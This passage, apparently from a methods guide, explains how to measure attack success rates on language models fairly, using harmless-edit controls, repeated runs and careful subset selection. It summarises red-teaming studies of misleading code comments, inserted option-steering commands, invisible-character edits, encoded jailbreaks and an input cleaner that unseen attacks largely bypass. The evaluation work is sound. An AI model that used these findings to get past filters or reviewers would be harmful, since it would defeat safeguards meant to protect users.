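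Thornton came close to the full design. Each of the 100 code samples has versions with no comments, accurate comments, neutral comments, and misleading or openly adversarial comments, all with identical executable code. The neutral comments can serve as the harmless edit. The five commercial models found between 91% and 95% of the flaws with neutral comments and about 92% to 94% with adversarial ones. No model's score differed by more than about 3 points between the two. Thornton's own tests compared adversarial comments with no comments and found no statistically significant change for any of the eight models in the study. DeepSeek Chat's score rose 4 points from no comments to adversarial ones, and half of that rise also appeared with neutral comments.

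The results for the open-source models are harder to interpret because Thornton tested those models only without comments and with adversarial ones. Llama 3.3 70B found 72 flaws without comments and 71 with adversarial comments. In the second run it missed 12 of the original 72, for an ASR of 16.7%, and found 11 others. If the model gives nearly the same verdict every time it reads the same code, then the comments changed 23 verdicts, and the gains nearly offset the losses. If its verdicts vary between runs, many of those 23 changes may be noise. A run with neutral comments would have helped to distinguish these cases, and a second run without comments would have measured the noise directly.

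Among the commercial models, adversarial comments coincided with 14 new misses on 11 samples. On one sample, the same comment fooled three models, which makes it the study's best candidate for a real adversarial failure, though it would barely show in an average over 100 samples.

### Building the harmless edit

To build a sham for an inserted sentence, the team has to decide what makes the attack adversarial. In the 40-question test, the distracting sentence and the sham are both irrelevant to the answer, so irrelevance can't be the difference. If the distracting sentence contains a number that a careless solver might use in the calculation, the sham could be a sentence without a number, of the same length and style and in the same place. The team should count length in tokens, the chunks of text that the tested model reads, because two sentences with the same number of words can have very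 different numbers of tokens.

Several sham sentences are also better than one, because a single odd sentence could easily distort the result on 40 items. In the *Antares-Smaug* study, five wordings of the same kind of command succeeded on 27% to 45% of items for the fine-tuned model. With two groups of neutral texts, the model lost 15.9% and 22.0% of its correct answers.

Khan and Akhil P also built a graded series of shams by taking an attack apart. Each inserted text contains some of the ingredients of a command to pick a wrong option, and the figures give the share of initially correct items on which the model chose that option:

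| Inserted text | Released model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A command that names no option | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| The bare name of the wrong option | 22.2% | 7.1% |
| A sentence denying that it is the answer | 31.9% | 3.4% |
| A passing mention of its name | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| The most effective of five commands to choose it | 66.0% | 37.1% |

Much of the attack's effect on the released model comes from naming an option. The model chose the named option on nearly a third of items even when the sentence said that this option was *not* the answer. The fine-tuned model, whose 2,818 training examples included 109 with written injections, mostly handled the denial correctly.

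The choice of sham therefore changes the excess ASR a great deal. For the released model, the five commands succeeded on 49.6% of items on average. Subtracting the rate for an unrelated word leaves 48 points, while subtracting the rate for a passing mention of an option leaves only 9. Both subtractions are legitimate. Users can take the larger figure as a measure of how much harm such a sentence can do, while researchers can use the smaller one to see how much the command adds to the effect of naming the option. But an experimenter whose supposedly harmless sentence happened to mention an option would get the smaller figure and might mistake it for the larger one.

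For a paraphrase attack, the harmless edit is another paraphrase by the same rewriter, instructed only to preserve the meaning. It goes through the same checks and changes about as much text as the attack. If the attack generates many paraphrases and keeps one that makes the model fail, the harmless edit can be picked at random from the same candidates. The two versions then differ only in how they were selected.

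An ordinary paraphrase changes many answers even when average accuracy barely moves. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, reworded 200 GSM8K questions in two ways each, keeping the numbers and answers, and tested five open models. Average accuracy on the original and reworded questions differed by at most 4.5 points. Yet SmolLM2-1.7B, the model with the largest difference, scored differently on the original and its rewordings for 83 of the 200 questions. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain these changes, although a length limit that cut off some answers may have contributed. Without a harmless edit for comparison, a test of a paraphrase attack would count the questions where the model did worse after rewording as successful attacks.

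For an attack that makes small changes to an image's pixels, the usual sham is random noise of the same size. Attacks normally work within a limit, such as a maximum change per pixel, and tend to use all of it. Noise drawn evenly from the permitted range would be smaller on average, so it is fairer to change each pixel by the full amount, up or down at random. Another option is to add the perturbation computed for one image to a different image, which keeps its texture but removes its fit to the image. This doesn't suit perturbations designed to work on any image. Sham images must be resized, rounded and compressed in the same way as the attacked images, because each of these steps can change a prediction by itself.

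Some edits have no obvious harmless version. When Khan and Akhil P inserted an invisible character after every visible one, the fine-tuned model lost 72% of its correct answers. The inserted characters carried no message that a harmless version could leave out, and the damage across 16 such character edits closely followed the growth in the number of tokens. A harmless edit that increased the token count just as much would amount to the same attack. In such cases the meaningful comparison is with the cleaned run, and repeating the cleaned run can show how much of the loss is noise.

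### When the sham is a poor match

However carefully a team writes its sham, the sham may disturb the model a little more or less than the attack would have done without its adversarial content. Opoku and Banahene have a way of handling this kind of mismatch. They were auditing models for prior exposure to test questions, and compared accuracy on a question's published wording with accuracy on fresh rewordings. They write the observed gap as

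Δ = τ + *b*

where τ is the part due to exposure and *b* is the gap that rewording would produce anyway. Nobody can observe *b* for questions that have already been public. They estimated it from 60 mathematics and 40 science questions that they composed themselves, never published, and reworded under the same rules. These are *negative controls*, cases in which the effect of interest can't be present, so any gap must have another cause.

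The gap in the control questions may not equal *b* for the public ones. Opoku and Banahene assume that the two differ by at most a chosen amount, ρ, and widen their interval for τ by ρ at each end. They show results for several values of ρ fixed in advance. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points, intervals that assumed no mismatch contained the right value 44.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

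The same idea applies to the excess ASR. If the side effects of the attack and the sham differ by at most ρ, the failure rate due to the adversarial content is within ρ of the excess ASR, before allowing for chance. In the 40-question test the excess is 20 points. Side effects could explain all of it only if the distracting sentence were 20 points more disruptive than the sham for reasons unrelated to the distraction.

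Small control sets make real effects hard to detect. Opoku and Banahene claimed exposure only when the result was still clear after subtracting the control gap. In simulations at their sample sizes, this rule detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% of mathematics audits and 11% of science audits. Without the subtraction, the figures were 96% and 100%, but those results couldn't distinguish exposure from the effect of rewording. One of their ten null results would have become a positive finding if they had ignored the uncertainty in a control gap measured on 40 questions. A sham run avoids part of this problem because it uses the same items as the attack, so every item has a control. Its failure rate is still an estimate, and the team shouldn't subtract it as if it were exact.

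A control can also fail because it picks up part of the effect being measured. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the public questions. Relative to questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings therefore showed only about 6 points of the 25-point effect. The sentence that mentions an option's name has the same defect when used as a sham, because it contains part of what makes the attack work.

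Their check on the scoring code is easy to reuse. They randomly labelled one version of each control question as the "original" and confirmed that the gap, averaged over every possible choice of label, was exactly zero. In the four-run design, the team can give the scoring code the cleaned outputs twice, with the second copy labelled as attacked. The code should report no losses and no gains.

### Give every run the same number of attempts

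Suppose a model answers an item correctly 95% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, without any attack. If the team scores the attack by a best-of-10 rule and gives the harmless edit a single attempt, an attack that does nothing will have an excess ASR of 35 points.

The jailbreak comparison described earlier, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts, had this flaw. The jailbreak that received one attempt had produced 500 successive versions of its attack text while searching, but the experimenters tested only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 for a fairer comparison.

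Generation settings have to match too. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per request from Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. The two rates can diverge because the single-attempt rate is an average, which doesn't show how success is spread over the requests. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If all 100 succeed a fifth of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. More randomness moved the models towards the second pattern.

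Plain resampling reached 0.83 in the test described earlier, while the best jailbreak reached 0.88 under a different judge. Resampling is therefore a strong baseline for any jailbreak scored by best-of-K, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend requiring new jailbreaks to beat it clearly. For a tougher test, they suggest randomly changing the request on each attempt, which is close to a sham run with K attempts.

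Attempts made while searching for an attack also count. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for short phrases that would make a classifier fail when placed in front of any input. They generated 256 candidates and chose among them mainly by the damage they did. As a control, they took 256 random phrases from the same text generator, without the search, and kept the most damaging one.

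On positive film reviews, the eight-word phrase found by the search cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 89.0% to 27.0%. The best random phrase cut it to 43.2%, so the search accounted for about 16 points of the drop. Another classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, the phrase found by the search cut accuracy from 89.8% to 0.00%. The best random phrase cut it to 0.03%, so the search added almost nothing to an apparently perfect attack.

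A random phrase chosen as the worst of 256 is no longer harmless. Comparing the attack with this control shows what the search adds, while an unselected phrase shows the effect of inserting text. Song and colleagues also chose the phrases on one set of items and measured them on another. A team with only 40 items may do both on the same set, which lets the attack fit the quirks of those items. In that case, the team should choose the sham phrase on that set too.

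Defences can also benefit from extra attempts. One defence Thornton tested reviews each piece of code twice, once with its comments and once without, and counts a flaw as found if either review finds it. This raised detection to 96.1%, compared with 93.2% for a single review without comments. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Reviewing the same version of the code twice would show how much.

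### When cleaning changes the attack

In the four-run design, the attack always follows the cleaning, so the adversarial effect applies only to cleaned inputs. It may be quite different on raw ones. A clearly worded question might protect the model from a distraction, or it might make the distraction easier to understand. A fifth run, with the attack applied to the raw items, measures this *interaction*:

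interaction = (attacked − cleaned) − (attacked without cleaning − raw)

Suppose the model gets 9 of the 40 raw questions right when the distracting sentence is added. The attack then lowers accuracy by 22.5 points on the raw questions and 15 on the cleaned ones. The interaction is −15 − (−22.5) = +7.5 points, which is how much cleaning reduced the drop in accuracy.

When cleaning and the attack interact, the size of the cleaning effect depends on the order of the steps. Cleaning the raw items and then attacking them gives +17.5 for the cleaning and −15 for the attack. Attacking the raw items and then adding the repairs gives −22.5 for the attack and +25 for the cleaning. Both sum to +2.5, and neither is the true split. The team should report all the runs, or at least say which order it used.

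Interactions can be large. For one Mistral model in the study by Machado and colleagues, encoded requests with the answer template succeeded 85.2% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the template alone and 0% for the encoding alone. The rate with neither can't be below zero, so the interaction is at least 85.2 − 22.9 − 0, or about 62 points. The 85.2% can't sensibly be divided between the encoding and the template, because neither did much without the other.

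On a hard subset, the formula can suggest that cleaning strengthened the attack when it only gave the model more correct answers to lose. If the model gets only 5 raw items right, the attack can flip at most 5. After cleaning, the model may get 20 right, and the attack can then flip up to 20. Reporting the share of initially correct items lost in each condition, next to the interaction in points, makes this effect visible.

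### The model and the deployed system

The runs so far can show whether the *model* is vulnerable. A company that puts the model into a product also needs to know whether the *system* is vulnerable, including any cleaning done before the model reads the input. That takes a different experiment because the steps happen in a different order. In the test pipeline, the attack comes after the cleaning and reaches the model intact. In the product, the attacker writes the input before it is cleaned, so the cleaning may remove the attack. If the product doesn't clean its inputs, the relevant comparison is between the raw items and the same items attacked without cleaning, and testing on cleaned items may make the product look safer than it is.

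Testing a system that has a cleaner means attacking the raw input, cleaning it, and comparing the result with unattacked input put through the same cleaner. Khan and Akhil P did this with a program that removes invisible characters, converts look-alike letters back to ordinary ones, collapses repeated words and deletes sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases. They built it using four families of edits and froze its code before seeing any results for the other families.

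The cleaner cut the fine-tuned model's ASR from 22.9% to 6.5% (a 72% reduction) against the two known families that try to steer the model with inserted text. It cut ASR from 36.8% to 27.0% (only a 27% reduction) against three families of sentence attack it was not built for. The cleaner didn't change accuracy on unattacked items, so improved baseline answers can't explain either reduction. Testing only the known attacks would have made the cleaner look far more protective than it was.

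How well a cleaner works depends on what its designers know about the attacks. Khan and Akhil P wrote a second cleaner knowing the full list of attack families. It reduced the ASR on the same three families to 15.5%. It also cut the damage from a set of character tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%, while the frozen cleaner had reduced it only to 23.7%. They label these results as informed and don't count them as evidence of protection against unseen attacks. Cleaning can also create a new weakness. When they renamed the options to single letters so that a name in the text would match nothing, sentence attacks became less effective, but the ASR for edited option descriptions and added decoy options rose from 6.1% to 15.5%.

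The cleaner protects even less when the attacker can try several texts. Khan and Akhil P calculated how often at least one of 34 unseen attack texts would succeed on an item. The rate was 87.0% without the frozen cleaner and 84.2% with it, compared with averages of 23.2% and 18.1% for a single text. These 34 attempts have no matching harmless control. The control would need 34 different harmless texts per item, because Laya calculates its probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer, so repeating one input would give the same result. Nobody measured the control rate, but the single-word results suggest it would be much lower, since an unrelated word almost never led to the attacker's option.

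The figure of 27% is also specific to this test. Khan and Akhil P wrote the unseen attacks themselves, with at most five wordings per family for the sentence attacks, and already knew these attacks when they built the frozen cleaner. Language models wrote the items and their labels, and all the tested models share one architecture. Someone else's attacks might get past the cleaner more or less often. For a small in-house test, it is better to freeze the cleaner first and then have someone who hasn't read its rules write the attacks. That person should also write some harmless inputs containing phrases the cleaner might delete, since a cleaner that removes ordinary sentences can cause failures even when there is no attack.

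## Count losses and gains item by item

The totals from the four runs can show that an attack did damage, but they don't show which items it damaged. For that, the team needs a table with one row per item and one column per run, holding a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Take a new invented test of 60 hard items. Reading each row in the order raw, cleaned, attacked gives eight possible patterns:

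| Pattern | Items | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 20 | Right in all three runs |
| 110 | 4 | Right until the attack |
| 101 | 1 | Wrong after cleaning, right again under attack |
| 100 | 1 | Wrong after cleaning and under attack |
| 011 | 6 | Right after cleaning and under attack |
| 010 | 3 | Right after cleaning, wrong again under attack |
| 001 | 2 | Right only under attack |
| 000 | 23 | Wrong in all three runs |

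Summing the rows with a 1 in each position gives 26 correct answers in the raw run, 33 in the cleaned run and 29 in the attacked run. Comparing only the raw and attacked runs would show a gain of 3. Cleaning produced 9 gains and 2 losses, a net change of +7. The attack then produced 3 gains and 7 losses, a net change of −4. The ASR on items answered correctly in the cleaned run is 7/33, or 21%.

Without the cleaned run, the team would calculate the ASR from the 26 items that the model got right in the raw run. Five of those are wrong under attack, which gives 19%. This is close to 21% only by coincidence, because the two counts share only four items. The fifth raw-to-attacked loss is the 100 item, which the attack didn't cause, since the model already got it wrong after cleaning. The raw comparison also misses the three 010 items, which the model got right only after cleaning and then got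 wrong under attack, so anyone reading the failures would overlook three that the attack may have caused.

The three totals alone barely narrow down the ASR. A fall from 33 to 29 could come from 4 losses and no gains, an ASR of 12%, or from 31 losses and 27 gains, an ASR of 94%. Publishing the eight counts takes one small table and lets readers calculate any of these rates.

### Set the losses against the sham run

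Some of the 7 losses might have happened with any inserted text. The team therefore looks up how the same 33 items did in the sham run:

| | Wrong under attack | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong with the harmless edit** | 2 | 2 |
| **Right with the harmless edit** | 5 | 24 |

The attack broke 7 of the 33 items and the harmless edit broke 4, so the excess ASR is 7/33 − 4/33, or about 9 percentage points. The two items that failed under both edits cancel out, leaving 5 that only the attack broke and 2 that only the harmless edit broke, which gives the same excess of (5 − 2)/33.

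Roughly three of the five attack-only failures are probably due to the adversarial content, but these runs can't show which three. Two items failed with the harmless edit and passed under the attack, presumably through ordinary variation, and the same variation should produce about as many failures in the other direction. The adversarial content may also matter for the two shared failures, since an item fragile enough to fail after any edit could still be one that the distraction would have broken. The tests in the next section address whether a split of 5 to 2 is more than chance.

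### Why the rate is above zero with no attack

Attack success rate (ASR) would be above zero even if the second run used identical text, because ASR counts losses and ignores gains. Items the model first got right by luck may be wrong the second time, while items that go from wrong to right are left out because the denominator includes only items the model first got right.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model answers an item correctly with probability *p*, independently in each run. The chance that it is right in one run and wrong in the next is *p*(1 − *p*). Adding this over all items gives the expected number of losses, and adding up *p* gives the expected number of initially correct items, so with no attack

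expected ASR ≈ Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

For 60 items of three kinds, the sums look like this:

| Chance of a right answer | Items | Expected right in the first run | Expected losses in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| All | 60 | 30 | 6.9 |

An attack that did nothing would therefore score 6.9/30, or 23%, which is more than the 21% in the worked example. If the model had a 0.95 chance of answering each of the 60 items correctly, the same attack would score 5%. Most of the losses come from items the model gets right about half the time, and a hard subset is likely to contain many of those.

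The team has to measure this floor because accuracy alone doesn't determine it. At 50% accuracy, the floor is 0% if the model always gets the same half of the items right, and 50% if it has an even chance of getting each item right on each run. The easiest way to measure the floor is to run the cleaned items a second time.

Comparing gains with losses also gives a rough check, because variation alone produces as many gains as losses on average (6.9 of each in the table above). The attack in the worked example produced 7 losses and 3 gains, which suggests some real harm, though the counts are small.

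*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this run-to-run variation *prediction noise* and notes that studies of people can rarely measure it directly. A person can't forget having answered a question, and a doctor can't undo a treatment and try again. But experimenters can have a language model answer the same question afresh as often as they like, so they have little excuse for not measuring the noise.

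A common test of multiple-choice performance shuffles the answer options and counts how often the model's choice changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared those changes with the ones that occur when the same question is simply repeated. Gpt-6-luna was the only model whose answers changed more often with reordering than with repetition by a margin whose interval excluded zero. For the other models compared, the data can't separate the effect of the new order from ordinary variation.

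### Flips under compression and rewording

Developers who compress models have had the same problem with totals. One compression method, *quantisation*, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Developers usually checked the result by comparing accuracy before and after. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed also measuring *flips*, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, while flips reached 13.6%.

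The number of flips is the sum of losses and gains, so it measures how much a change disturbs the model's results, not how much it harms them. In the 60-item example, the cleaning flipped 11 items and the attack flipped 10, so the cleaning was more disruptive even though it helped. An attack study should count losses and gains separately.

Gains can keep up with losses because a model's wrong answers change more easily than its right ones. This helps offset the fact that, on a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about a one in three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues traced the balance to the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's most likely option and its second most likely. A small disturbance is more likely to swap these two options when the gap is small. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama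 2 model, the average margin on MMLU was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

If a third of the changed wrong answers become right, these figures imply that 4.4% of all wrong answers turn into gains. Gains and losses would then balance at an accuracy of about 47%. On a hard subset where the model gets only 30 of 100 answers right, there would be 1.5 losses and about 3 gains, so a meaningless disturbance would raise the score. These rates are averages over a whole test and would differ on a real hard subset, so the example shows only that a model's starting accuracy can affect whether its score rises or falls.

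The flip count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43% on MMLU. Those changes matter when an attacker wants a particular wrong answer. An item with the pattern 000 may have moved from the model's own mistake to the option the attacker chose, and ones and zeros alone would not record that change. The table should include each answer as well as whether it was correct.

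#### Losses without an attacker

Harmless rewording has a similar effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question, using deterministic decoding to rule out differences from sampling. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of 1,040 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test in their original wording. Its score was 38.4% when each question was graded by the majority verdict across its wordings.

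That 0.1-point difference is the net result after 11.3% of the initially right answers became wrong and 7.2% of the initially wrong ones became right. The percentages have different denominators, roughly 398 and 642 questions, so they represent about 45 losses and 46 gains. Subtracting one percentage from the other would wrongly suggest a net harm of 4 points. Losses and gains can be compared as counts or as shares of all items, but not as shares of two different groups.

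Loss rates were highest where the denominators were smallest. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, got only about 11 of 1,026 questions right in the original wording, and about 8 of those 11 became wrong across the paraphrases, a loss rate of 73% with no attacker involved. Accuracy fell by only half a point because the model had so few right answers to lose. When a model is nearly always wrong, a right answer may depend on one lucky wording, so an attack on such items will seem to have a high success rate whatever it contains.

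Imperfect paraphrases could account for some of the losses. Faghih and colleagues filtered theirs with a judge model and a second model that checks whether two sentences imply each other, and human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs had the same meaning. When they added a stricter judge on GSM8K, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original and majority verdicts differed fell from 3.09% to 1.98%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. Flawed rewording therefore explains perhaps a third of GPT-4.1's already small effect and hardly any of GPT-3.5's.

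The measured loss also depends on the counting rule. GPT-4.1 got only 25.0% of the SimpleQA questions right in every wording, so about a third of its initially right answers failed at least once. Under the majority rule, the loss was 11.3%. An attack study that generates several variants per item should be compared with the one-third figure if it counts any failure, and with the 11.3% figure if it takes a majority.

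### Sort the effects of the cleaning too

The team should count losses and gains from raw to cleaned items the same way it counts them from cleaned to attacked. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* calls a rewrite of a mathematics problem *effective* if a wrong answer becomes right, *harmful* if a right answer becomes wrong, and *ineffective* if a wrong answer stays wrong. In the 60-item example, the cleaning was effective on 9 items, harmful on 2 and ineffective on 25. The scheme has no name for the other 24, which stayed right, but the team still needs them for its denominator.

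The rewriter in that study had instructions to cut unnecessary description and shorten the problem while keeping its meaning. One original problem stated that 50 people joined a football club, 60 joined a table tennis club and 70 joined at least one of the two. It asked for the probability that a member of the football club had also joined the table tennis club, which is 0.8. The rewrite kept the question but dropped all three numbers. The model made up numbers and answered one third. If a pipeline had inserted a distracting sentence in the same step, the wrong answer would have looked like a typical adversarial failure.

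Some rewrites were counted as ineffective because of marking errors. One answer key gave the set of numbers from −2 up to but not including 1 in set-builder notation, and the model gave the same set as the interval [−2, 1), both before and after the rewrite. The study classifies this as an answer format error. A parser that recognised the two forms as equal would have marked both answers correct, and the item would belong in the denominator of the ASR.

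The study also shows which items the rewriting helped. The model, Qwen3-8B, first answered each problem twice. If the answers disagreed, it answered twice more, and problems on which the second pair also disagreed formed a group with severe disagreement. Accuracy before and after rewriting was as follows:

| Problem set | First two answers agreed | Severe disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 63.4% → 61.1% | 4.1% → 27.8% |
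| Gaokao 2023 (English) | 87.3% → 85.8% | 20.0% → 58.0% |
| Math500 | 94.2% → 93.4% | 33.3% → 68.3% |

Rewriting slightly hurt accuracy on the items the model was sure of and greatly improved it on the unstable ones. A hard subset contains more unstable items, so cleaning will tend to produce many gains there.

The gains in the right-hand column may be somewhat too large. When two answers to a problem disagree, at most one can be correct, so accuracy across such pairs can't exceed 50%, whatever the model's real ability. The "before" figures match the accuracies published for the sorted groups, which suggests that they come from the same answers used to sort the problems. If so, a fresh answer to the unrewritten problem might also have done better. Answering each of those problems once more without rewriting it would show how much of the gain comes from the rewrite.

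### Run each item several times

With one run per condition, every item is either a loss or not, and a fragile item looks the same as one the attack reliably breaks. Repeated runs replace that yes or no with an estimated probability of failure. Suppose the team runs four of its items 20 times in each condition and counts the right answers:

| Item | Cleaned | Sham | Attacked | Attack failures minus sham failures |
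|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 19 | 4 | +75 points |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 19 | 8 | 7 | +5 points |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | −5 points |

Only item A shows a clear adversarial effect. The model gets item B right about half the time in every condition. It usually fails item C when any sentence is inserted, even a harmless one, and item D is nearly always too hard for it. Yet a single cleaned run followed by a single attacked run would show a loss on item A 76% of the time, on C 62%, on B 25% and on D about 9%. A list of losses from one pair of runs could easily include B and C as well as A.

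The ASR can be calculated from these probabilities too. Write *p* for an item's share of right answers in the cleaned runs, *f* for its share of failures under attack and *s* for its share of failures with the harmless edit. Then

ASR ≈ Σ *p f* / Σ *p*

excess ASR ≈ Σ *p*(*f* − *s*) / Σ *p*

Each item counts in proportion to how often the model gets it right, so the team doesn't have to label item B "initially correct" because of one lucky answer. For the four items, the ASR is 68.5% and the sham rate is 38.3%. The excess is 30.2 points, nearly all of it from item A. If the team uses reruns of the cleaned text instead of a sham, *s* becomes 1 − *p*, and the sham rate reduces to the noise formula given earlier.

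Another way to use repeated answers is to compare them in pairs. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) defines a flip rate for a prompt *x* by collecting *K* answers to its original version and *K* to its changed version:

*g*(*x*) = (number of differing pairs) / *K*²

This uses all the data and is steadier than a single flip (*K* = 1), but it doesn't remove the noise floor. If you compare the pairs as right or wrong, half of them differ for item B, even though the attack had no effect on it. The difference between the two failure rates is zero for that item, so this difference is a better measure of what the attack added.

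#### Noise that remains after 20 runs

Twenty runs still leave much uncertainty about each item. If the model has a 50% chance of a right answer in both conditions, the two observed shares of right answers will typically differ by about 16 points. These errors cancel if you average the signed differences over many items, but not if you take absolute values first or pick out the worst items.

In their study of meaningless added text, Zhang and colleagues reported the average fall in accuracy among the worst-hit tenth of questions. They also reported *instability*, the average size of the change in a question's accuracy, regardless of direction. To estimate how large both figures would be if the text had no effect, they simulated 1,000 experiments, drawing both the "with text" and "without text" answers from those given without it. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 4.6 points,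 compared with 2.2 in the simulations. The net accuracy change of +0.3 points doesn't reveal the remaining 2.4 points of instability.

Noise also inflated the losses among the worst-hit tenth of questions. On MMLU-Pro, it accounted for 10.6 of the 20.6 points these questions appeared to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, where gpt-5.5 averaged 12.9%, noise accounted for 12.6 of the 16.9 points, or about three quarters, even with 20 answers per question in each condition.

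Splitting the runs avoids the problem more directly. The experimenters choose the worst items using half of the runs and measure the damage on the other half, then swap the halves and average. The average damage was 5.3 points for the same model and test, close to the 4.3 that remained after subtracting the noise. A team that wants to identify the items its attack broke can do the same by finding candidates in one set of runs and confirming them in another.

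Confirmed failures may still be specific to one model. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes measured in one half of a model's runs on MMLU-Pro correlated with those in the other half at 0.73 on average, so they were largely repeatable. The average correlation between different models was 0.00. Each model therefore needs its own list of fragile items, at least for disturbances of this kind. But a deliberate attack may fool several models on the same item, as one deceptive code comment did with three models in Thornton's study.

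Dropping the ambiguous questions would not have removed the instability. Three models rated each question for ambiguity, and their ratings had no relation to how much gpt-5.4's accuracy changed. The model's own uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*) without the added text, correlated modestly with the size of the change (0.21 when the two figures came from separate runs), but it did not predict whether accuracy on a question would rise or fall.

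Jailbreak tests can use the same method, replacing the probability of a right answer with the probability that a request succeeds. In the resampling test by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success probability of many individual requests fell as randomness increased, but the average stayed nearly flat.

For a system such as Laya, which always gives the same answer to the same text, the noise formula gives a floor of zero, even though harmless rewording may still turn many right answers into wrong ones. The repeats therefore have to be different harmless versions of the item, matched by an equal number of attacked versions. If the system answers all 20 harmless versions correctly and fails on most of the 20 attacked ones, that is much stronger evidence of a real adversarial failure than a single changed answer.

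## Choose the subset fairly and allow for small numbers

Teams often build a hard subset by running a model on a large test set and keeping the items it gets wrong. Choosing items this way can change accuracy a lot on the next run, even if no one has cleaned or attacked the items.

### Why failed items improve on their own

Suppose a pool has 500 items that a model answers correctly 90% of the time and 100 items that it answers correctly 20% of the time. The team runs the model once and keeps every item the model fails.

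| Chance of a right answer | Items in the pool | Expected to fail and enter the subset | Expected right on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 600 | 130 | 61 |

The model scored 0% on these 130 items when the team picked them. When it answers the same items again, unchanged, it gets about 61 right, or 47%. Fifty of them are easy items that entered the subset because of one unlucky answer, and the model usually gets them right the next time. This is *regression to the mean*. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, because luck contributed to the first result and doesn't repeat.

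If the team cleans the 130 items before the second run, the cleaning will seem to have raised accuracy by 47 points. Even an attack that lowers accuracy can seem to raise it. Suppose an attack cuts the chance of a right answer from 90% to 70% on the easy items and from 20% to 10% on the hard ones. The model then gets 43 of the 130 right, or 33%. That is 33 points higher than in the selecting run, but 14 points lower than in a fresh run of the unattacked items.

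Making more attempts per item reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked claims that language models improve by training on their own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, before any such training, 60 recent AIME problems 128 times each, and it never solved 25 of them. When they repeated the evaluation with the same model, it solved 7 of the 25, each exactly once in 128 attempts. An existing measure would count this as the model newly solving 28% of the problems previously out of its reach. Across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the pooled figure was 17.6%.

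Comparisons between model versions show a similar pattern. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), accuracy mostly rose on questions where the earlier version scored low and fell on questions where it scored high. The paper attributes this partly to the limits of the scale, since accuracy near 0% can only go up, but luck in the first measurement would have the same effect. The paper argues that regression to the mean doesn't explain everything, because different subjects declined in different model families (physics for Llama 3.1, law for Qwen 3).

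### Select on one set of runs and measure on another

The simplest remedy is to discard the run used to select the items. The team runs the selected items again, unchanged, and uses the new run as the baseline, which would be about 47% in the example. Xu and colleagues did this when they needed problems near the edge of the model's ability. They chose 1,163 of 10,999 problems based on 8 answers each, then measured the baseline with 128 new answers per problem.

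Requiring items to fail more than once makes the subset harder. If the team keeps only items that fail in two separate runs, it can expect about 69 items, 5 of them easy, and a score of 25% on a fresh run. With three runs, it can expect about 52 items and a score of 21%. The team still needs the fresh baseline, because the model scored 0% on the chosen items in every run used to choose them.

The team can also use other models' results to select items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) chooses a small set of informative items using one group of models and checks the set on models outside that group. The tested model's luck then does not affect which items are chosen, so its first run is a fair baseline. However, items that are hard for other models may be easy for the tested model.

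Models that helped select the test items are at a disadvantage when tested on them, because their own mistakes helped to choose the items. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favours grammar items that tricked a panel of five models. It included 9% of the candidates that had tricked no panel model and 95% of those that had tricked four or five. To see how much of the near-chance scores came from selection, the developers re-scored five model configurations on 541 more typical items. That comparison set is itself biased towards easy items, because it contains only items that had tricked at most one panel model.

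Choosing a hard subset sometimes requires no model. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) ranked 1,280 items by features of the problems themselves, such as whether a shortcut method fails on them, and froze roughly the top tenth before calling any model. For another part of the test, it kept families of problems in which the model Sonnet 5 failed at least two of three trial items, then drew new items from those families for the evaluation. Drawing new items suits any test set built from templates, because a lucky or unlucky answer on a trial item doesn't carry over to a new one.

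### The same bias among initially correct items

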